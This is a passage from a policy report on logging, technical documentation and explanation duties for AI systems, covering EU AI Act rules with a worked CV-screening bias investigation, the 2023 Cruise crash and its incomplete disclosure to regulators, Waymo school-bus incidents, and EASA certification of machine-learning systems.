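Some systems will be exempt from these duties for much longer. A system that was on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer that sold even one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones. An employer could therefore buy software in 2029 that keeps no logs, as long as the supplier first sold it in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For other systems, much will depend on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change.

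### From the developer's file to the applicant's explanation

Suppose a software company (the supplier) sells a system that scores CVs from 0 to 100, and a hotel chain (the employer) uses it to decide whom to interview. The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the employer the "deployer".

Under Article 11, the supplier must write the technical file before the first sale, keep it up to date, and make it clear enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system is meant to optimise, and the relevance of its parameters. The supplier must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. The file must include signed and dated test reports and the metrics used to test for discriminatory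 effects.

The entry on what the system optimises may be the most revealing one in a CV-screening system's technical file. Two systems can both score applicants from 0 to 100 but be trained for different goals. One trained to imitate recruiters' past choices may copy their prejudices, while one trained to predict who will stay for two years may penalise anyone who resembles people who left early.

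Small and medium-sized companies, and those that have just outgrown that category, can give the same information in simplified form. The file also includes the supplier's plan for monitoring the system after sale. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027.

The employer normally receives instructions for use under Article 13, not the technical file. The article also requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the employer to "interpret" its output. This use of "interpret" is closer to NIST's than to this report's, because a recruiter has to understand what a score of 64 means for her decision, not how the model's parameters produced it. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, how people should oversee it, and how to collect and read the logs. They must also describe any technical means of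 explaining the output, but only "where applicable", so a supplier whose system has none could argue that it has nothing to describe.

The supplier must keep the technical file for ten years after putting the system on the market, but logs can be deleted much sooner. The supplier and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. If an applicant complains eight months after the system processed her application, the authority may be able to read how the supplier designed the system but find no record of what it did with her application.

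*Article 86* also entitles a job applicant to a "clear and meaningful" explanation from the employer, which must cover what part the AI system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were. This right covers all the high-risk uses listed in the Act except critical infrastructure. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the applicant and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It is broader than the GDPR right in that it still applies when a recruiter sees the system's score and makes the final decision. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. An article from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

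BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) takes a more hopeful view. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, campaigned for Article 86 and argues that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The rejected applicant would need to know which parts of her CV counted against her, not just that software had scored it and a recruiter had agreed. The employer can tell her this only if the supplier's system provides the information.

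An Austrian government guide, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right under Article 86. The amendment did not move that date, but it postponed the rule that makes a listed use high-risk, so it is unclear whether an applicant can already rely on the right. Even if she can, the employer may have no logs or instructions to base its answer on until December 2027.

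### What a log has to capture

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people notice when a system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, help the supplier monitor it after sale, and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

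For a CV-screening system, the details will have to come from standards. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is a draft international standard on logging for AI systems in general. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) is a European draft that relies on the international one and ties it to the Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment, a stage called enquiry. Both are planned for publication in mid-2027, about six months before the duties start for listed uses. The details that follow come from the international draft of November 2025 and the European draft of May 2026, so they may change.

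Under CEN's definition of traceability for Article 12, an authority or the supplier must be able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it was the version placed on the market and was operating within its intended purpose. This is a modest aim, since an authority could confirm both points about the hotel chain's system without learning why any applicant received her score.

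The same draft defines an event as a change in the system or its circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. If a weekly bias check fails to run, for example, that counts as an event. Both drafts largely let the supplier choose which events to log, but it must base the choice on risk. The international draft also requires the supplier to justify its criteria in the technical documentation. CEN adds that if the harm from a hazardous situation would be irreversible, the company must keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause.

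ISO/IEC lists the events that should trigger a log entry. Many occur in normal operation, such as a user's request, its outcome, a software error or an unusual input. Automated monitoring can also trigger an entry when it detects bias, an attack or a drift in the model's performance. Human oversight can too, for instance when a recruiter overrules a score. The bias trigger works only if somebody has built a monitor that compares groups, because logging scores one by one does not detect that women are scoring lower.

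A typical log entry contains the time, the component that produced the entry, the type of event, its severity and the data. For errors, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the drafts, adds the error message, any recovery attempts, and whether the system notified the user.

Logs are weak evidence if the company that keeps them can secretly edit them. The international draft therefore includes checks that the records are accurate, complete and free from tampering. A common technique is to give each record a code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code. Anyone who changes an old record must then recalculate every later code to hide the change. A supplier that controls the whole log could still do this undetected unless it regularly deposits the latest code with someone outside the company.

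Storing logs costs little for a system like this one. If the hotel chain receives 4,000 applications a month and each record takes 5 kilobytes, the log grows by 20 megabytes a month. Keeping the CVs too, at half a megabyte each, adds 2 gigabytes a month. Storage costs matter more for systems that process continuous data, such as video. ISO/IEC warns that logging can also slow a system down. Under its draft, suppliers may vary how often they record a stream, such as by recording more often during a cyberattack. They must also document what the system does when its log memory is full.

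Privacy is the harder limit on logging CVs, because although replacing names with codes helps, a detailed work history can still identify someone. VDE says companies should keep long-term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes, and should share them only with outsiders who can protect them and delete them when they are no longer needed. But if the supplier deletes the inputs and keeps only the scores, nobody can later rerun an application to see what went wrong.

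According to the introduction to the international draft, developers also cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. They have to choose the fields to log before they know which questions an investigator will ask.

### One record from a CV-screening system

A supplier that followed both drafts might produce the record below. It combines the entry for the applicant's score with the later entry for a recruiter's review. The fields are invented because the drafts do not set a fixed format.

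| Field | Entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 21 March 2028, 09:26:41 UTC | When the system scored the CV |
| Source | Scoring service | Which component made the entry |
| Event and severity | Score produced; routine | What kind of event it was |
| Model version | 4.3 | Which model was running |
| Pass mark | 70 | Which setting applied |
| Applicant | A-20771 | Whose CV it was, for someone who holds the key to the codes |
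| Inputs | Six years in hotels; diploma; two languages; 14-month career break | What the model received |
| Score and result | 64; not shortlisted | What the system recommended |
| Warnings | None | Whether monitoring found the CV unusual |
| Review | Recruiter R-118 confirmed the rejection at 11:02:15 | Who could have overruled it |
| Integrity code | 9f3c…e1 | Whether anyone has changed the record |

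This record is enough to settle several complaints. If the applicant suspects that the software missed her diploma, the record shows that it did not. If she thinks the employer raised the pass mark after she applied, an investigator can compare the setting with those in earlier records. The record also identifies the recruiter who confirmed the rejection, but it does not show how carefully he read her CV. Nor does it explain her score of 64. Her career break is one of four inputs, and the record does not show whether it lowered her score by thirty points or not at all.

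### Using a month of records to investigate a fall

At the end of March 2028, the hotel chain notices that it has shortlisted fewer women than usual. In each half of the month, 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied. The chain shortlisted 30% of the women and 31% of the men in the first half, but 18% of the women and 30% of the men in the second. With groups this large, the fall of 12 percentage points in the rate for women is very unlikely to be due to chance.

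The log does not contain the applicants' sex, because the system does not use it. The employer asks for this information on a separate form and matches the form to the log through the applicant codes. This would be harder if the fall had affected an ethnic group, because data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council added an article to the Act in 2026 that lets companies use such data to find and correct bias, if no other data would do and they delete the data afterwards. Companies cannot pass the data to other parties, so the employer would have to make the comparison itself instead of sending the data to the supplier. The article does not require employers to make such checks.

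The employer's analyst checks the simplest explanations first. The women who applied in the second half of March had much the same experience and qualifications as those who applied in the first. The pass mark was 70 all month, and the log contains no errors. Recruiters overruled the system to add 10 women in the first half and only 4 in the second, which accounts for 6 of the fall of 120 women. But the log shows that the supplier replaced version 4.2 of the model with version 4.3 early on 16 March, and the fall began that day.

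The timing suggests that the new version caused the drop, but something else could have changed on the same day. The supplier has kept version 4.2, so the analyst asks it to rescore the second half's applications from the logged inputs. Version 4.2 shortlisted 290 women in the first half and would have shortlisted 287 in the second, but the new version shortlisted 176. The change of version therefore accounts for 111 of the drop of 114, and small differences between the applicants in the two halves account for the other 3.

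The analyst then sorts the applications by their logged inputs and finds that career breaks of more than a year explain the difference. The table shows how many applicants the system put forward before recruiters added anyone.

| | Version 4.2 (1–15 March) | Version 4.3 (16–31 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a long break | 112 of 400 (28%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| Women without one | 178 of 600 (30%) | 168 of 600 (28%) |
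| Men with a long break | 14 of 50 (28%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Men without one | 291 of 950 (31%) | 296 of 950 (31%) |

The new version rejects almost everyone with a long break, whatever their sex. But eight times as many women as men have had one, so the effect falls mainly on women. This could be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

The log shows that applicants with long breaks now fail, but not whether the model is responding to the break itself. These applicants may also have older qualifications or less recent experience, and the model may be lowering their scores for one of those reasons. To find out, the supplier could remove the break from applicant A-20771's data, leave everything else unchanged and score her again. If her score rises from 64 to 78, the break was enough to make her application fail. Shapley values could show how much the break and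 her other details each contributed to her score.

Neither the log nor these tests would show how the model came to treat breaks this way, but the technical file may. It might show that the supplier retrained version 4.3 on data from a new customer that had rarely hired anyone returning from a break. The test report in the file might compare the model's accuracy for men and women but not the share of each that it shortlisted, so the supplier could have passed the new version without noticing the problem.

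The investigation succeeded partly because of choices that Article 12 does not specify. The supplier had logged the inputs and kept the old version, and the employer could match applicants to their sex. If the log had held only times, versions and scores, the analyst would have known that something went wrong on 16 March, but would have had to go back to the CVs to find the career breaks.

If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, Article 26 requires the employer to stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authority. The supplier also has to consider whether version 4.3 was a substantial modification. If it was, the supplier needed to reassess the system before releasing that version.

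### Who judges whether the material is good enough

Before the first sale of the CV-screening system, its supplier checks the system and its file against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that they comply. No outside body is involved. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently involve an outside certifier, which the Act calls a notified body. High-risk products follow the assessment procedure in their own product law. If that law lets manufacturers that follow official standards certify their own products, they can do so only if they also follow standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for the system.

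The CV system's technical file may therefore well go unread outside the supplier until something goes wrong. A market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products already on sale, then has to examine it. Under Article 74, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the supplier must give the authority full access to its documentation and to the system's training, validation and testing data, where relevant and necessary to the authority's work. Access can be remote. The authority can also ask for the logs.

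Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the supplier's data and documents, or have found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, and in the hotel example they would hinder the investigation little. An authority that had the training data could see how rarely people with career breaks were hired, and it could test the system by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the break. It might find out less from the source code, because what a model has learned is in its parameters. Where notified bodies are involved, they can demand access to the trained model and its parameters as a last resort.

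Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body, can also access the documents. Since the 2026 amendment, they must request them through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the supplier or the employer if necessary. If the documents do not show whether discrimination has occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to arrange a test of the system. This could help rejected applicants, who have no right to run such a test themselves.

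The European Commission's AI Office directly supervises some systems, including most that a company builds on its own general-purpose model (the Act regulates these models separately) and those that form part of very large online platforms. The CV-screening supplier would answer to the AI Office if it had built its product on its own language model, but to a national authority if it had licensed the model from an unrelated company.

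The 2026 amendment set out the AI Office's powers in detail. The office can order a company to provide access to a system, explain it, and preserve data and documents. During an inspection it can copy records and question staff. It can appoint outside experts, which matters if its own staff cannot evaluate what a company gives them. A company that defies a formal decision requiring it to supply information faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

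A company can face a separate fine for giving misleading answers to the AI Office, a national authority or a notified body. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a supplier with a turnover of €2 billion, that is €20 million. For smaller companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €30 million could pay at most €300,000. A company need not reply to an informal request from the AI Office, but it can still be fined if it replies with false information.

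### Does the Act say what a good explanation is?

The Act requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" and an explanation to be "clear and meaningful", but it sets no measure for either. It does not specify how closely an explanation must match the model, how stable it must be, or how to test it. Sovrano and colleagues had to rely on a legal expert's view of what each duty required. If the hotel chain told a rejected applicant that "relevant experience" was the main element of her score, neither of them would have an agreed way to check whether that was true.

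One reply is that EU product laws are not supposed to contain such measures. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains that since 1985 these laws have set "essential requirements" and left technical details to European standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Another reply is that a single measure would be a mistake, because different uses need different explanations. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a recruiter rejecting a CV needs different information from a surgeon using a diagnostic device.

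These replies work better for logs than for explanations. Under CEN's definition of traceability, an authority can test the logs by trying to reconstruct from them which version was running and whether the employer used it as intended. Neither logging draft contains a comparable test for the reasons behind a score. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from Estonia's standards body, EVS, describes the first European standard published for the Act, but that standard covers how a company manages quality. Proportionality can indicate that a hiring decision deserves a better explanation than a film recommendation, but not whether the explanation is true.

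A future standard could fill the gap by requiring suppliers to change the inputs that an explanation names and report how far the scores move, as the FinRegLab study did for credit models. The CJEU may also help by reading Article 86 as strictly as it read the GDPR in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

Until then, the fines for misleading answers will be easier to apply to some statements than to others. An authority could use the log to disprove a claim by the supplier that version 4.2 was running on 21 March, but it would have to run its own tests to check a claim that career breaks had little influence on the scores.

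## Self-driving cars: vehicle records and the Cruise crash of October 2023

A self-driving car needs far more detailed records than the hiring system in the last section, because a crash can depend on a decision made in a fraction of a second. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had thrown her into its path. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's engineers knew about the dragging by the next morning, but its staff did not mention it when they briefed state and federal regulators that day.

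Cruise commissioned two investigations. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with a California regulator and attached Exponent's review, with the parts the company considered commercially confidential blacked out.

### What the car records and how engineers replay it

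Cruise's car had cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Perception software turned the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a category, position and tracking number. A neural network then predicted where each object would go, and planning software chose the car's path and sent commands to the steering and brakes. The car recorded data from each of these stages, as well as its wheel speeds and any faults. Investigators also need to know which software version was running, as with the hiring system.

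To replay a crash, engineers load the records into a viewer that shows the camera images beside a drawing of the scene as the software represented it. They step through the frames to find the first point where the two differ, for example where a person on camera is missing from the software's object list or is listed at the wrong location. They then trace the error to the command it caused. Exponent spent several days at Cruise doing this with Webviz, a viewer Cruise had developed. It also inspected the car and its maintenance records, and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

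Engineers can also run changed software on the recorded data to see whether the car would have acted differently. This works best for a single decision, because once the simulated car leaves its real path, the recording no longer shows how other people would have reacted to it.

### The crash, second by second

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection towards a woman crossing the far side against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car first touched her.

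| Time | On the street | In the car's records |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The woman is walking towards the intersection | Lidar detects her; the software labels her a pedestrian and tracks her |
| −7.9 | She steps into the far crosswalk | Tracking continues |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | No prediction that she or the Nissan will enter the car's lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | Tracking has become intermittent; speed is 18.4 mph |
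| −0.25 | The car is about to reach her | Software detects something in the way, and commands braking and a turn to the right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Software detects a collision and classes it as a side impact |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Anti-lock brakes activate |
| +1.78 | The car stops | Speed reaches zero |
| +1.83 | The car moves off again | Software is carrying out a pull-over manoeuvre |
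| +3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion | Traction control activates |
| +5.8 | The car is still dragging her | A mismatch in wheel rotation registers as a fault and triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest | Final position is about 20 feet beyond the first stop |

The software had predicted paths on which the woman and the Nissan could collide. But when it planned the car's route, it checked only whether either would enter the car's lane, not where a collision might throw her. Exponent lists this as a contributing factor, although it doubts that the car could have avoided her. To do so, the car would have had to start braking the instant she landed, 21.5 feet away, but it started about half a second later. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

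Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since people typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect. But it concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

### Why the car moved again

The software's response to a collision depended partly on which side of the car had been struck, which it determined from the object's tracked position just before the impact. The woman was lying face down in front of the car, where the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car. The software classed the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

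The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

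After the Nissan hit the woman, the software repeatedly lost the label "pedestrian". The replay also showed that this made no difference to the second movement, because the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian when choosing its response to a collision. The wrong position did affect the second movement.

Finding this out did not require interpreting a neural network, because the software's stages produced results that a person could compare with the camera images, and its design documents described how it chose a response to a collision. The same method cannot explain why the prediction network expected the woman to stay out of the car's lane. It would also reveal less about a car that used a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, because such a car would produce fewer intermediate results to check.

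Exponent depended on Cruise for the data, the viewer and much of its understanding of the software, and it could not guarantee that the data were accurate or complete. The public version of its review blacks out most of the perception evidence for the last moments before the impact and most of the detail on the car's response afterwards, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot check it.

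### What Cruise told the authorities

At 3:45 a.m., about six hours after the crash, a Cruise director told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman underneath. He inferred this from data the car had sent to Cruise's remote assistance centre. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials later that day.

Before its meeting with Cruise, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked how the car had behaved "following impact". According to notes from Cruise's preparations, one of its lawyers called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Staff nevertheless decided to play a 45-second video from nine cameras and wait for questions. The video kept freezing because of a poor internet connection, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and NHTSA did not ask about it. The agency learned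 of it from a copy of the video that Cruise sent a few hours later.

That afternoon, Cruise filed the written crash report that NHTSA requires. NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form, but Cruise left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging. He had sent the draft to the lawyer who had called the movement the biggest issue. In an update a week later, Cruise reported nothing new. It added the dragging on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

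The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also met with Cruise the day after the crash. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recalled playing the full version, with interruptions. A search of the presenter's computer could not establish which version the DMV was shown, although Cruise could reconstruct the car's movements to a hundredth of a second.

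The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency. When it asked for a longer video from nine cameras, Cruise prepared one from six, which staff attributed to technical problems in their messages. The six-camera video lacked the lower front views that showed the impact and the second movement most clearly. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the original 45-second video that day, 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it.

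Cruise's briefing for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials went better. The officials saw the full video without interruptions and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had.

Engineers could therefore use the car's records and design to find out what it had done and why, but regulators depended on Cruise to give them that explanation. Even a video that played perfectly would have shown that the car moved again, but not that its software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. Cruise explained that mistake in a recall report to NHTSA on 2 November, a month after the crash. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise said its new software would have kept the car stationary.

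### Penalties and the question of intent

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. It also had to report every 90 days on its software updates, its cars' known traffic violations and the metrics it used to judge safety. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a criminal fine of $500,000 that November. Prosecutors agreed to hold back the charge for three years while Cruise met certain conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission fined the company another $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

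These payments total about $2.1 million. The lost business probably hurt Cruise more, since the company paused its driverless service in every city and cut almost a quarter of its staff.

It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm found it implausible that Cruise would hide the video from the DMV while sending it to NHTSA the same day. But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

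The two accounts are partly compatible, because the charge concerned the written report, while Quinn Emanuel's argument was mainly about the video. The admission still seems to deserve more weight, because the law firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's.

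NHTSA already had the full video when it received Cruise's incomplete report, but this did not protect the company. The agency and the prosecutors treated the written description as a separate duty, which Cruise could not meet by handing over footage and leaving officials to notice the important details.

### What companies must report and record now

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current US rules for reporting crashes. It applies to automated driving systems and to driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it, and if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle needs towing.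 Companies can include less serious crashes involving these systems in a monthly report.

The main reporting deadline is now five days after the company learns of the crash, up from one day. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the amendment as a significant easing of some duties that leaves the basic structure in place. Under the new deadline, Cruise's first report would have been due on 7 October instead of 3 October. More time may help a company that is still analysing its data, but Cruise's engineers had already found the dragging when the company filed its one-day report.

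The order took effect on 16 June 2025. An incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, so the public may not see this part of a report, which is the part Cruise got wrong. NHTSA found that under earlier versions of the order, companies had made errors even in basic entries, reporting some driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

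According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told the agency on 23 January 2026 that one of its cars had struck a child near a school that day. Waymo filed the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

Many other countries apply United Nations vehicle regulations, which require cars to store certain records on board. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that take over driving in a motorway lane. The car must record the date and time of each event in which the system is switched on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency or minimum-risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision. Regulation No. 160 requires event data recorders, which store details such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash.

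These records are good at showing whether a person or the system was driving. They would have been much less useful for the Cruise crash, where nobody was at the wheel. An investigator could have seen that the car detected a collision and then began a manoeuvre, but not that it had misjudged where the woman was or that its map was wrong.

In 2024 the UN forum that writes these regulations adopted broader guidelines for automated driving, as groundwork for binding rules scheduled for 2026. Under the guidelines, a manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe, and keeps monitoring and reporting on the system once it is on the road. The safety case and reports come closer to an explanation, although much of their content concerns the system in general rather than a particular crash.

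### Waymo and the school buses

The US reporting order covers crashes, so a car can break a safety law without triggering a report if it hits nothing. In 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and passed close to children who were getting off. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* reported that NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles Waymo's cars had driven.

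NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, shows how much the agency now asks for. For each incident, Waymo had to give the exact software and hardware version, state whether the car had any faults at the time, and describe the causes. It also had to supply:

- all video from 30 seconds beforehand until the end of the incident, including anything relevant to safety that happened after a collision
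- any video of staff helping the car remotely
- a combined view that matched the video with the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users, and everyone's speed
- a brief explanation of the decisions that led to the collision or possible violation

If the combined view did not make the car's behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add further views of its perception and planning data. The letter also included a request for details of any relevant design changes made since March 2020 or planned within the next 120 days.

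A company in Cruise's position would find it hard to answer a letter like the one NHTSA sent Waymo without revealing that its car had dragged someone. The video would have to run until the car came to rest, the matched view would show the planned path leading forward again, and the company would have to explain why. But NHTSA would still rely on the company for both the views and the explanation. The agency did not ask for a way to rerun Waymo's software on the same data, which would have let it test the explanation itself.

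In its public response, Waymo told CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). That figure is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road, but it does not explain why they passed stopped school buses.

Waymo's December 2025 recall did not fully solve the problem of its cars illegally passing school buses, as Koopman noted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents separately from NHTSA, described another incident, on 12 January in Austin, Texas, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its preliminary inquiry found that a remote assistance error had allowed the car to pass the bus, according to School Bus Fleet's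 *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). An investigator with only the car's planned path might have blamed the driving software. To find the mistake, the investigator would have needed the record of what the remote staff told the car.

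## Aircraft: explainability as a condition of certification in Europe

An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that a system is safe before it enters service, so explanations come earlier in aviation than they did for Cruise or Waymo. In Europe, that regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regards explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) set special conditions for certifying such systems, because the agency's specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability.

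### From a written requirement to a line of code

Engineers who write conventional aviation software start with a requirement for the whole system and break it into smaller ones, until each corresponds to a few lines of code. Suppose a system must sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A certifier can trace that requirement to the line that compares the height with 500, and to the tests for that line. She can also trace each line back to a requirement. A line without one is suspect, because it may do something nobody asked for.

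A neural network that finds runways in camera images also has a top-level requirement, such as locating the runway's corners to within a set margin. But that requirement can't be traced to specific parts of the network, because nobody writes a rule for what a runway looks like and no single parameter stands for "white paint" or "parallel edges". The code that runs the network is easy to trace, but the same code could run a good network or a bad one, so tracing it doesn't show whether the network meets the requirement.

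EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and training. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, Werner (2025) likewise considers it unsuitable to certify such systems on requirements alone.

EASA's alternative is "learning assurance", which means evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the network performs well enough on data it has not seen. The agency set this out in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not law, but the agency can apply it to an individual certification project.

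### Levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority passes from the person to the machine. The need for explanations in the cockpit changes with the level.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, using information from the system | Display that points out nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing cockpit rules |
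| 1B | The person, with help in choosing | Assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to judge the proposal |
| 2A | Both, with a fixed division of tasks; the person can override | Automatic set-up of the aircraft for landing | What the system has decided or done |
| 2B | Both, sharing plans and reallocating tasks | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and agree a plan |
| 3A | The system, unless the person steps in | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to step in |
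| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

At Level 3B, the whole burden of explanation moves to the engineers and the records. The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2.

A separate scale, the development assurance level, rates software by how much harm its failure could do, from A (potentially catastrophic) down to E. EASA will initially accept only level C or below for networks trained on labelled examples, and only level D for those trained on unlabelled data. The agency explains that it has little operating experience with its guidance and does not yet have ways to demonstrate some of the hardest objectives at the higher levels. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes give a component a lower level because an independent component would catch its errors. EASA does not yet allow this for components that contain a network.

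### What the developer must prove about data and training

The developer first defines the network's operating limits, which EASA calls its operational design domain. For a camera system, these might include height, distance, weather and brightness. The data must cover the whole range, and the developer must show that they are representative, correctly labelled and traceable to their source.

The developer then divides the data into three sets: one to train the network, one to compare versions during development and one for the final test. It must quantify how well the network's performance should carry over to new data and check that figure against the test set. It must also show that small changes in the training data or in an image do not greatly change the result.

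The developer must repeat much of this testing after converting the network to run on the aircraft's own computer, because conversion can change its behaviour. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. They call this process W-shaped because training a network adds a second V.

### One explanation for the crew, another for the investigator

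EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. This definition covers both explaining a single output and understanding how the model works, so it includes much of what the Bank for International Settlements calls interpretability. The agency divides explainability by audience.

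The crew needs an explanation that helps it judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. For a proposed diversion, this might include the goal, the factors that counted most and the source of the weather data. A system that can lower the landing gear should notify the pilots beforehand, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision as it happens, and the explanation can come later. Pilots should also be able to ask for more detail, and their training should teach them enough about the system to work out some of the reasons for its decisions themselves.

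Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need more detail and have more time. The explanations they receive should connect inputs to outputs, reveal remaining bias and help to rule out unintended behaviour. For image networks, the agency suggests methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. It calls these methods illustrative because research is still changing them.

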